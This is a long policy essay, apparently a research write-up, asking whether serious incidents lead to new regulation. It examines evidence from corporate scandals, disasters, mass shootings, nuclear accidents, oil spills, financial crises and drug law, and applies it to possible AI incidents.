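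They also found a stronger relation in the other direction. New rules in each of the previous three years raised the likelihood of a scandal by 12%. The rules may be badly enforced, some may backfire, and companies may move their misconduct to areas the rules do not cover. A more innocent explanation is that a rule can turn accepted conduct into a scandal. Until 1977, American companies that bribed foreign officials could treat the payments as a cost of doing business. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made them a crime, and the SEC brought eight cases under it in the first ten years and more than fifty within twenty.

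The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a government required developers to report serious failures, the number of known failures would probably rise, and a careless reader might think the rule had caused more failures.

Even the 6% is somewhat optimistic as a guide to AI, because Hail and colleagues counted misconduct as a scandal only if it caused a public outcry and prominent press coverage. Their estimate leaves out frauds that reached only the specialist press, and many AI incidents will also fail to attract wide public attention.

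### Natural disasters and the policies meant to limit them

Floods, earthquakes and storms give researchers far more events to study. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested the "disaster-reform hypothesis" in 85 countries. It measured policy using grades from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations programme for reducing disaster risk. Governments graded their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning, public education and emergency preparation. The study compared each country's average grade for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015.

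The study then measured whether each country had suffered more than usual from natural hazards between 2007 and 2011. It compared each country with its own history because the hypothesis is about extraordinary events, and a flood that is routine in Bangladesh may be extraordinary in Canada. The data came from a database of 10,976 events going back to 1970, but most of these events only provide the historical baseline. The test itself has a sample of 85 countries.

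Of the 85 governments, 63 reported that their policy had improved. But countries with more disasters than usual in the preceding few years, or with more deaths, more people affected or greater economic losses, did not report more progress than other countries. The correlations were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

Countries varied widely around the averages. Japan and Chile are both rich, and both suffered economic losses several times their long-term average in this period. Japan's included losses from the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which led to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of any country, while Japan reported none. The largest improvement was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

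There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Governments graded themselves, although they had little to gain from inflating the grades because no money depended on them. Countries that began with high grades had less room to improve, but the researchers checked for this and found it made no difference. The grades also cover general policy on natural hazards, so Japan's zero does not mean that it left its nuclear safety rules unchanged. Most of the 22 activities are not regulation in the sense used here, since a government can, for example, improve its early warning system without placing a new duty on anyone.

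Some of the same researchers also studied cities. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported taking in 2018 and 2019 to adapt to natural hazards. Of these measures, 47% targeted the same type of hazard that had recently struck the region, such as flood defences after a flood.

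This figure looks more encouraging when one works backwards from the measures than when one compares cities. In a comparison of cities, the frequency and severity of disasters had only a limited effect on the measures they took. The number of deaths made little difference. Economic losses did lead to more measures against the same type of hazard, but only in countries with stable politics and a civil service that appoints people on merit. Recent disasters had more effect than older ones. Cities with more frequent disasters also took fewer measures against hazards they had not recently experienced.

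### Mass shootings and American gun law

Mass shootings closely fit the definition of a focusing event. In the United States, they also raise the issue of gun control, on which the two main parties have long disagreed.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020), in *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy*, estimated that a single mass shooting increases the number of firearm bills introduced in a state by 15% in the following year. They compared changes in legislation in states that had a shooting with changes over the same period in states that did not. Their data cover 169 public mass shootings, 20,409 bills and 3,199 enacted laws, according to the accompanying slides (Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra, *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*).

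The increase amounts to two or three extra bills in an average state, a strong reaction to events that caused about 0.1% of American firearm deaths in those years. The slides include a rough estimate that each mass-shooting death affected the number of bills about 125 times as much as an ordinary gun homicide did.

However, the effect on bills, the first step on the ladder of responses, did not carry through to stricter law. A shooting changed the number of enacted laws that tighten gun control by an estimated -5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, with a margin of error from roughly -22% to +16%. The data are therefore consistent with modest tightening, but a large average effect in the state where the shooting happened, within the following year, is very unlikely.

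Some legislatures loosened gun restrictions after mass shootings. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened restrictions rose by 120% in the year after a shooting, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*. Republican legislatures also introduced 50% more gun bills than in other years, compared with 11% more in Democratic ones. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state passed a law that allowed schools to arm teachers. The law's supporters and opponents agreed that the shooting had exposed a serious problem, but they drew opposite conclusions about the remedy. Supporters thought that armed staff could stop the next attacker.

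The method misses national responses and delayed effects. If a shooting prompts legislatures across the country to act, the comparison states change too, and the estimate leaves out the national response. This may have happened after the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The estimate also covers only one year ahead. Sandy Hook led to the creation of Everytown for Gun Safety, a well-funded campaign group that later helped to elect a legislature in Virginia which passed stricter laws. Figures from the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organisation, suggest that the balance between tightening and loosening gun laws has since changed. States passed 42 laws that tightened gun control in 2020 and 14 that loosened it, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

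Severity may also matter. An earlier draft of the article (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin 2019) found that states under both parties passed more laws tightening gun control after shootings that killed at least ten people. But such shootings are so rare that the result comes from only 11 cases, each covering one state in one year. It is therefore only weak evidence that very large disasters lead to more regulation.

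More recent work on individual politicians is consistent with the main result. Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used votes on gun bills to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive. They checked whether legislators moved along the scale after one of 53 mass shootings in or near their district. On average they did not, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but small shifts. One Republican told the researchers that party leaders had warned him each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars in the next election, but the researchers could not confirm this.

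Frey and Kirk's *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions* found that mass shootings generally increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, but that school shootings increased it among supporters of both parties. However, Baldwin and Iwasaki's *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (2026) found that political contributions from both sides of the gun debate also rose after school shootings in elections to the House of Representatives. In close races, the two increases offset each other and had no measurable effect on the result.

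### Which of these settings is most like AI?

Corporate scandals are the closest match to AI incidents. A frontier model comes from an identifiable company, and a legislature can place duties on that company, as it can on a firm that publishes false accounts. This is a reason to give more weight to the small positive effect that Hail and colleagues found than to the null results for floods and shootings.

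Most of the countries in the study, however, had accounting rules and bodies that revised them for much of the period, and a scandal could speed up work already under way. A light-touch AI regime has much less of this work to speed up. A corporate scandal also involves conduct people regard as wrong, and often as illegal. After an AI failure, the developer may be able to argue that it broke no rule and followed normal practice, much as Massengill's owner did in 1937. That argument might make new rules seem more necessary, or it might persuade people that nobody was to blame.

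Natural disasters resemble AI incidents least. No company causes an earthquake, so there is none to regulate, and the government itself must do most of the preparation for the next one. The 85-country study therefore doesn't show that governments would ignore a failure caused by a company. The comparison is more useful for harms that governments would address by strengthening other systems, such as the computer systems of hospitals and power grids, whoever built the AI. The finding that cities respond more to economic losses than to deaths is also relevant, because a cyberattack by an AI system could be extremely expensive without killing anyone.

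How far AI resembles gun policy depends on whether political parties settle into fixed positions before a serious incident happens. If they do, the incident will probably lead to a burst of bills, little tightening, and perhaps some loosening. For example, after an attack with a foreign AI system, a government might ease restrictions on its own developers so that they can build better defences. It might also use the alarm to pass a weak national standard that overrides stricter local ones. President Trump's order of December 2025 already aimed to override state laws.

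### What base rate does the evidence support?

None of these studies gives a percentage that can be applied to AI. To calculate a true base rate, researchers would need a full list of serious incidents in comparable industries and would have to judge whether each one caused a regulatory upgrade. Hail and colleagues come nearest, but they measured how scandals change the odds of a new rule and did not trace individual rules to individual scandals. The 4.5% comes from an invented example, and the real figure for AI could be several times higher or lower.

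Across three very different settings, the average effect of a serious event on later rules was either small or too weak to detect. A reasonable starting assumption is therefore that an AI incident will probably not lead to a regulatory upgrade by itself within a year or so. The famous examples in drug and securities law are not a good reason to expect more, since people chose them because the law changed. But the assumption is weak, because Chile and Japan responded very differently to similar losses. The details of an incident and of the government that faces it could justify a much higher or lower estimate.

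Even if each incident is unlikely to change the law, a change can still be likely eventually. If each serious incident independently has a 4.5% chance of producing an upgrade, the chance that at least one of *n* incidents does so is 1 − 0.955ⁿ. This is about 37% after ten incidents, 60% after twenty and 90% after fifty.

In practice, one incident affects whether the next leads to regulation. WorldCom had such a strong effect partly because it followed Enron, and a series of AI failures could build pressure in the same way. It could also reduce pressure if people come to see such failures as normal. In either case, disasters may eventually bring regulation even if the next one does not. A government that plans to tighten its AI rules after the first serious incident is relying on the chance that a single incident leads to regulation, which is much lower than the chance that at least one of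 several does.

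## Why do some disasters change the rules and others not?

Average effects hide a lot of variation. Congress rewrote oil-spill law after the *Exxon Valdez*, most mass shootings have left gun law no stricter, and Chile and Japan reacted very differently to similar losses. Researchers who study individual crises explain such differences by listing the conditions under which an event leads to new rules. Their lists overlap, and most of what they contain fits under five headings:

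- clear attribution, so that people agree on what caused the harm and who was responsible;
- a ready solution, such as a drafted bill or a safeguard that somebody has already tried;
- an institution able to act, with the expertise and legal standing to turn a decision into rules;
- harm that reaches people with political weight, or that they can easily imagine reaching them;
- aligned interests, meaning that those who could block new rules gain from them or stop resisting.

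By July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act met all five conditions. The false accounts were traceable to named companies, a Senate committee had a bill, the SEC could enforce it, voters' pensions were shrinking, and the accounting industry had effectively stopped lobbying. But the lists of conditions come from people who had famous cases like this one in mind, so comparing similar events that ended differently is a fairer test.

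### Significant and cosmetic change

A government can respond to a disaster without changing much. *Policy Shock* (2017), the book in which *Recalibrating risk* appeared, compares ten cases from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in industrialised democracies. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that masked inaction to tighter standards. Wiener's slides from the same project, *Recalibrating Risk: Crises, Perceptions and Regulatory Change* (2014), list a government's options, including new personnel, more monitoring, heavier penalties, reorganised agencies and money for research. Several of these would not be regulatory upgrades. Replacing an agency's head, for instance, places no new duty on anyone.

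Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, suggested that a crisis is more likely to bring a significant regulatory response if officials have already invested heavily in a reform that opponents blocked, and if the harm is severe and has recognisable villains and victims. Advocates also need a persuasive story about what went wrong. A series of crises has more effect than a single one, because it adds to the pressure and gives people time to refine their proposals.

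He also included "proximity", which covers similar technology and institutions as well as geographic distance, because people ask whether the same thing could happen to them. Thalidomide was close to Americans, since their own doctors had been giving it to patients. An AI failure in a foreign hospital would be close to any country whose hospitals ran the same model, but politicians in countries that didn't use it could blame the failure on poor management abroad.

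Balleisen warned that change often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and policies are hard to write. A response that looks cosmetic after a year may not look that way later.

The book mostly covers crises that changed some rules, so his list is a better guide to how far rules change than to whether they change at all. Balleisen and colleagues name possible counterexamples from outside their cases, including Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. They also cite the American acid rain programme, part of the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, as a regulatory change that came without a crisis.

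### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. About 140,000 people left the area anyway. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

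US rules changed quickly after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC tightened its oversight and overhauled operator training and emergency planning, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* also describes legislation from Congress. Within nine months the industry formed its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI. INPO relies on detailed inspections and pressure from other operators. INPO alone would count as self-regulation, but the NRC's new requirements were a regulatory upgrade.

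The Three Mile Island accident did not lead to a treaty. NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes* credits the accident with speeding up the creation of safety review teams at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1982. These teams visit only countries that invite them. Other governments had little reason to want more, since no dangerous radiation had crossed a border and American officials could fix the faults themselves.

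Chernobyl was different in both respects. The explosion at its fourth reactor on 26 April 1986 spread fallout from Soviet Ukraine and Belarus to Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation two days later, and it did not give a full account until late August. Governments adopted two binding conventions in Vienna on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

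One convention covers assistance after a nuclear accident. The other, the IAEA explains, requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send significant radiation across a border. It entered into force on 27 October 1986, a very short regulatory lag. OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to it.

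The IAEA made this speed possible. It employed both nuclear specialists and people who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to find a neutral host during the Cold War. Nuclear operators also had a model to copy in INPO, which was created after Three Mile Island, and after Chernobyl operators around the world founded a similar association.

The two conventions, however, cover only what a state does after an accident and contain no rules on how to build or run a reactor. Moscow's neighbours were angry that it had not warned them, and a duty to warn required little enough that every government, including the Soviet one, could accept it. Agreement on reactor design would have been much harder to reach in five months.

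In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed 20,000 people in Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant. Tens of thousands of people were evacuated, and radioactive water leaked into the Pacific for a long time (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues 2017, *Introduction*). The accident has the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl, but members of the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with a non-binding action plan.

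The location of the harm may explain the difference, since the evacuations and most of the damage from Fukushima were in Japan. The two conventions of 1986 also already existed, so Fukushima did not expose the same obvious gap in international law. The severity rating cannot explain the difference, and neither can the lack of an institution, because the IAEA still existed. Japan did replace its nuclear regulator in 2012, so Fukushima resembles Three Mile Island in that it led to substantial change at home but no new treaty.

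These three accidents span 32 years and differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives a reason not to treat "the rules changed" as a single outcome. Harm that crosses borders seems to matter a great deal for treaties, but the United States tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which did no measurable harm to people. That suggests a near miss with AI could be enough to tighten national rules, although the United States in 1979 already had a specialised regulator with power over every commercial reactor.

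### The ozone layer

Governments have also agreed on strict rules before a danger caused mass harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Chemical companies fought regulation for the next ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole forming in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and they have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

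Measurements of the ozone hole created much of the pressure for new rules that victims create in other cases. Nobody could point to a particular person whom the hole had hurt, and scientists were still debating its cause while diplomats negotiated, so the evidence of both harm and its cause was weaker than for Chernobyl.

The ozone case was much stronger on the other conditions. The United Nations Environment Programme had already built the framework for a treaty. DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, had alternatives it could expect to sell at a profit, so a global phase-out no longer threatened its business and might even help it. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation but backed a strong treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing. The Montreal Protocol let governments start with modest cuts and strengthen them later, so they did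 not have to settle every scientific question first.

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best precedent for strict AI rules without a disaster, but it is hard to copy. Several teams could measure ozone and compare results, but there is no equally accepted measure of how close a frontier model is to causing a catastrophe. DuPont could also sell a different refrigerant to the same customers, whereas a limit on the most capable AI models would restrict what their developers are competing to sell. That could change if safer designs became commercially attractive.

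### Two oil spills

The *Exxon Valdez* and Deepwater Horizon spills involved the same industry and the same national legislature, but Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the first and no comparable safety law after the second. In April 2010 a blowout on BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, many times what the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled in Alaska. The House approved a bill on offshore drilling that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The main statute prompted by the disaster, passed in 2012, dealt with how to spend the fines.

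Most of the five conditions were present. There were dead workers, ruined beaches and a well-known company to blame, and a presidential commission investigated the causes. A solution was also available, since Norway and the United Kingdom already required drilling companies to get the regulator's approval for a "safety case", a document that explains how a company will keep its operation safe. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) reports that the American regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had tried more than once to introduce such a requirement before the blowout. The industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked it each time.

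The missing condition was aligned interests. The agency that enforced safety also issued drilling licences and collected royalties, which were the federal government's second-largest source of revenue when the agency was created. Some officials received rewards for issuing licences quickly. Congress underfunded the agency's safety work, and its rules did not cover the techniques companies used in deep water. This evidence concerns the years before the blowout, so it only indirectly explains why the Senate did not act afterwards, but there is little reason to think the spill removed these interests.

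The rules changed without an act of Congress after Deepwater Horizon. Black writes that the United States adopted a system similar to the Norwegian and British ones. Writing in the same year, Balleisen listed the disaster, with a question mark, as an example of "limited/cosmetic change". The disagreement depends partly on what counts as change. A new duty on drilling companies is a regulatory upgrade whether it comes from a statute or an agency, but an agency can act alone only if an earlier law has given it the power. An administration that wanted to regulate AI developers after an incident might have no such law to use.

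### Banks, ransomware and COVID-19

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a crisis may be the only realistic route to binding international rules on AI. They studied three earlier crises and concluded that the outcome depends on how people frame the event, whether somebody has authority that others accept, whether there are established channels for making decisions, and whether the main players' incentives align.

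The paper treats the financial crisis of 2007–08 as the successful case. The crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States in July 2010 and to Basel III, an international framework for the capital that banks must hold. Governments also turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. According to the paper, this happened because all the major economies suffered at once, finance ministries and central banks could use emergency powers, and officials understood how the trouble was spreading.

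The explanation for these reforms is too simple. Black, discussing the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland and the wider crisis, describes events happening every day that models had predicted would happen once in several lifetimes of the universe. Officials may well have understood how panic spread from bank to bank once it had started, but that is less than knowing why the system was fragile. Having institutions in place was not enough either. The British financial regulator had wide powers before the crisis, but it felt unable to interfere much with the Royal Bank of Scotland's business because politicians wanted to protect London's position as a financial centre. The crisis changed what regulators could do with the powers they already had.

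WannaCry was ransomware, software that attackers use to lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run services in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. An independent researcher halted it on the first evening by buying an internet domain name. Investigators later attributed it to a group linked to North Korea.

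Wilkinson and colleagues say the WannaCry attack strengthened national cyber authorities and helped clarify which attacks states regard as unacceptable. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Their footnote dates the relevant United Nations norms to as early as 2015, two years before WannaCry, so the attack can at most have helped governments reaffirm them. They also acknowledge that WannaCry produced minimal international governance.

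The British reforms it describes, such as central coordination of cyber emergencies, improved the government's own response but placed no new duty on software companies, so they fall short of a regulatory upgrade. There may have been less pressure for one because Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, and the obvious lesson was that organisations should install their updates. If an AI incident had an equally simple technical remedy, legislators might conclude that it was enough.

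The scale of harm does not determine how strong the resulting rules are. COVID-19 was far deadlier than any other event in this comparison, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths and an estimated 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths, yet the international response was weak. The Chatham House paper attributes this to disputes over the origin of the virus, low trust in experts, competition for vaccines and a World Health Organization (WHO) that could not enforce its advice.

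The pandemic did produce some durable international rules. Governments amended the existing international health rules in 2024, and in 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement that is, in form, a legally binding treaty. The agreement took more than three years to negotiate. Governments concluded the treaties that followed Chernobyl faster, but those treaties also required less of them. The United States stayed out of the pandemic agreement, and governments postponed important questions about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. The agreement also gives the WHO no direct power to enforce it.

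### What could anyone have judged in advance?

The conditions are easy to fit to a case once the outcome is known. One explanation for the weak response to COVID-19 is that the WHO lacked enforcement power. But the IAEA's safety standards were also voluntary in 1986, and people credit that agency with making the Chernobyl treaties possible. Wilkinson and colleagues say financial reform succeeded partly because the crisis harmed every major economy, yet the pandemic struck every major power too. Someone who knew only how the two crises began could have reasonably argued for the opposite outcomes.

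The comparison also covers only nine events: the three nuclear accidents, the ozone hole, the two oil spills and Chatham House's three crises. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and many different theories would fit so few events equally well. In a proper test, people who did not know the outcomes would score the conditions for many incidents, and researchers would check whether high scores predicted new rules. None of the case studies discussed here did this.

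The conditions are still useful for preparation because people can assess some of them before a crisis. Wiener distinguishes the context before a crisis from the type of crisis and the choices people make in response. People can fully assess only the context beforehand.

| Condition | What people can check beforehand | What depends on the event |
|---|---|---|
| Ready solution | Whether a drafted bill or tested safeguard exists | Whether it addresses the harm that occurs |
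| Institution able to act | Its legal powers, budget and technical staff | Whether people accept its authority in an emergency |
| Aligned interests | Who opposes new rules, and how strongly | Whether opponents give way |
| Clear attribution | Whether companies keep records that investigators can obtain | Whether investigators find the cause and people believe them |
| Harm to people with political weight | Which groups are most exposed | Who is hurt, and whether others identify with them |

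The institutional condition looks weak for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues write that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to compel companies to disclose information or to evaluate their models independently. When the British government announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. According to the paper, the major developers spend more than that in a week. Investigators might also struggle to work out whether a failure came from the model, the business that deployed it or an outsider who manipulated it, and most of the evidence would be in private hands.

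Congress had already given the NRC authority over nuclear plants, so the agency could tighten its rules after an accident that did no measurable harm to anyone's health. At the start of 2026, no national regulator in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan or Australia had comparable authority over frontier models, so an equally harmless AI accident would first have to lead a legislature to create that authority.

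## Are rules made after a disaster good, and do they last?

If an AI incident led to a regulatory upgrade, the new rules would still have to reduce the danger at a tolerable cost and stay in force after the public lost interest. Some critics of crisis-driven regulation think alarmed legislators choose poor rules that are then very hard to remove. Others think the greater risk is that good rules weaken once the alarm has passed. Both sides take most of their evidence from American financial law. Drug law provides another test, because an economist tried to measure how the 1962 amendments affected patients.

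### The case against haste

Romano called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "quack corporate governance" because she thought Congress had prescribed remedies that do not work. Before 2002, many companies had voluntarily followed practices similar to those the Act later required. She checked four of the Act's rules against studies comparing these companies with ones that had not.

The Act requires the directors on a company's audit committee to be fully independent of its management. Of 16 studies, ten found no benefit from full independence, one gave mixed results and five found a benefit. Romano considers three of those five unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a director with financial expertise helps more, but the Act only makes companies disclose whether they have one. Romano also found that the great majority of 25 studies did not link an auditor's consulting fees to worse audits. She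 argues that some loans to executives served shareholders well, since the executives used them to buy more of their company's shares.

She complains that the main findings of this research were available while Congress was writing the Act, and that legislators missed or ignored them. This criticism is a little unfair, because seven of the 16 studies on audit committees are dated 2003 or later, although drafts of some may have circulated earlier. The studies also compare companies that chose their own arrangements. If companies with doubtful accounts appointed independent committees to reassure investors, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

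Her evidence on costs is less open to this objection. Between 2001 and 2004, small companies' spending on outside directors rose from $7.25 to $9.76 per $1,000 of sales, while large companies' spending rose by only 20 cents. One study she cites found that the number of companies leaving the stock market almost doubled after the Act, and that small companies were particularly affected.

Romano sees the same mismatch between problem and remedy in older laws. When American farm prices collapsed after the First World War, Congress passed the Future Trading Act of 1921 to control speculation in grain. In her account, prices had fallen because there was too much grain, and the farm crisis continued for years.

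Mistakes like these would matter less if Congress could easily correct them. Before 2002, the stock exchanges and the SEC set the rules on audit committees and consulting, and could revise them fairly quickly. The Act put those rules into a statute. Romano points out that Congress took more than sixty years to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act, a 1930s banking law that she regards as harmful. But people disagree about which old laws are mistakes, and after the 2008 financial crisis some reformers wanted to bring Glass-Steagall back.

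In a later essay, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano extended this claim to major American financial laws in general. Romano argues that Congress passes them in a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened, so it adopts ready-made solutions that often fit badly. The checks and balances of American government then make the laws hard to revise. Romano (2024) also reports that the regulatory impact of laws passed after financial crises differs significantly from that of laws passed at other times, though this difference alone does not show that the crisis laws are worse.

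She accepts that politicians facing an election will act during a crisis, so she would let them legislate but add a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) summarises her later proposal, which combines sunset clauses with a dedicated review once the urgency has passed.

In the review described in the earlier article, the regulator might have to examine the law after three or four years, consider the academic research on it and report to Congress. Romano doubts that an agency would recommend giving up its own powers, so she prefers a committee of outside experts, industry representatives and investors. She admits that sunset reviews create a lot of work for Congress and can come at inconvenient times.

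### What researchers later found about Sarbanes-Oxley

Other lawyers disagreed with Romano. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, agrees that the drafting was uneven and that Congress did not examine the Act in the usual way, but he thinks it improved corporate governance. He thinks many academics attacked it so fiercely because it went against their belief that companies and states, left to compete, would arrive at good rules. Romano did hold such a view, since she wanted to make the Act's governance rules optional or return corporate governance to the states. Brown also wrote that nobody yet had definitive data on whether the costs of some provisions outweighed the benefits.

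*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act. In surveys, well-informed people said the Act had improved financial reporting. Its direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies, as Romano had warned. These costs declined over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied the Act. The Act and the institutions it created survived almost intact.

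According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review concluded that many of the dire consequences critics predicted from the Act did not occur, but that it is also hard to show the Act was beneficial overall. One reason is that the Act applied to nearly all listed companies at once, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. Share prices, accounting practice and investors' vigilance would also have changed to some extent after Enron without a new law.

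The falling costs count against the strongest form of Romano's argument. Agencies can make a statute cheaper to comply with even when it is very hard to repeal. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, itself a response to a crisis, Congress also permanently exempted small listed companies from one of the most expensive requirements, an outside audit of their internal financial controls.

### Would a calmer Congress have acted at all?

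The Columbia law professor John Coffee accepts much of Romano's history. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he notes that since the South Sea Bubble of 1720, securities reform has seemed to pass only after market crashes. But he thinks this is because investors can win only at those times.

Investors are what political economists call a latent group, meaning a large number of people who share an interest but rarely organise because each has too little at stake. Banks and accounting firms are few, rich and permanently represented in Washington, so in normal times they usually prevail. A crash makes millions of people angry at once, and ambitious politicians can then gain by organising them. If Congress waits for calm, investors will no longer be organised and industry lobbyists will have the advantage again.

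The industry's influence returns after the law passes. Coffee calls the result a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation intensifies after a crash and then weakens as markets recover and attention fades. Regulation can weaken without any change to the statute, because regulators write exceptions into the detailed rules, legislators hold down the agency's budget, and officials bring fewer difficult cases. In *Regulating in the Light*, Taub (2015) described financial reform as "glacial" more than six years after the 2008 crisis began. The largest banks had grown, and she thought the rules still let them borrow far too much. She proposed public hearings after a crisis to keep politicians pushing for reform.

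Romano and Coffee therefore differ mainly over what would have happened without the rush. The histories of the two earlier reforms give Coffee some support. Arthur Levitt failed to get limits on consulting in 2000, about a year before the Enron scandal, and a Senate committee gutted Kefauver's drug bill shortly before the thalidomide story broke. However, a proposal that failed before a scandal was not necessarily a good one. If Romano is right about consulting fees, blocking Levitt's limits did not harm investors.

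Romano sees a sunset clause as a chance for Congress to correct a mistake. But if Coffee's theory is right, the clause schedules the decisive vote for a time when investors are paying least attention, and industry only has to block renewal. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would avoid this problem, but Congress could then ignore a finding that the law was useless. The default matters a great deal because doing nothing is usually easiest for legislators.

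### Peltzman and the missing drugs

The effects of the 1962 drug amendments are easier to measure, because researchers can count new drugs before and after. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single active formula that nobody has sold before, so the count excludes new combinations and copies of existing drugs.

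Peltzman, an economist, first asked how many drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate this equation:

new drugs this year = a + b × X + c × P − k × N

Here X is based on the number of prescriptions sold about two years earlier, P is based on spending on doctors' services at that time, and N is the number of new drugs that companies had introduced since 1945. A larger market should make companies want more drugs on sale, while drugs they have already developed should reduce the need for new ones. The equation fitted the earlier years well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Companies actually introduced about 25 fewer a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

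Having fewer new drugs would be good if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors fooled by exaggerated claims would learn from experience and stop prescribing a useless drug. If many drugs launched before 1962 were useless, demand for them should have fallen noticeably in the years after launch. It hardly fell. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 averaged 8.3% of sales in their part of the market both one and four years after launch.

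Peltzman then valued the loss using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. He valued the lasting benefits of one year's new drugs at $491 million before the amendments and $82 million after them, a loss of roughly $400 million for each year's drugs, or about 8% of prescription sales. He compared the overall effect to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

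Because this result relied on buyers' judgement, he also looked at experts' judgement. Illinois and California had lists of drugs they would pay for under public assistance. If the amendments had screened out bad drugs, a larger share of the newer drugs should have appeared on these lists. Illinois listed 31% of the drugs introduced between 1946 and 1962 and 27% of those introduced between 1964 and 1970. California listed 43% of the earlier group and 29% of the later one.

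Evidence from an American Medical Association drug guide was more favourable to the amendments. Peltzman used a deliberately broad count and found that the guide cast doubt on the value of 20% of the drugs it covered from 1960–62, compared with about 10% of those from 1964–70. But he calculated that the money wasted on doubtful drugs before 1962 was much smaller than the benefits lost afterwards.

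### How far to trust the estimate

The main weakness of Peltzman's method is its assumption that doctors can discover from experience whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, and others feel better because they expect to. A useless drug could therefore keep selling for years, and the method would count those sales as evidence of its value. Peltzman did find that older drugs described as doubtful in the medical association's guide lost about 13% of their market share each year, so doctors were learning something. But it is much less clear that they had learned enough after four years for sales to reflect a drug's worth.

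His estimate of the missing drugs is also uncertain, because it depends on an equation fitted to only 15 years of data and other things changed in the 1960s. Peltzman supported it with a comparison to Britain. The American flow of new drugs fell from 1.13 times the British flow in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71, which is good evidence that something specific to the United States contributed. But the productivity of drug research also fell in Britain over roughly the same period, though by less, which suggests that part of the American decline had another cause.

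The calculation covers only new chemical entities. It leaves out combination products, which the medical association especially criticized in its guide and which were among the drugs most likely to be useless. When Peltzman wrote, the National Academy of Sciences was reviewing drugs that had gone on sale before 1962, and the FDA eventually judged about three in ten of those products ineffective. That makes it hard to believe the market had already dealt with the problem, although the ineffective products may have accounted for a small share of spending.

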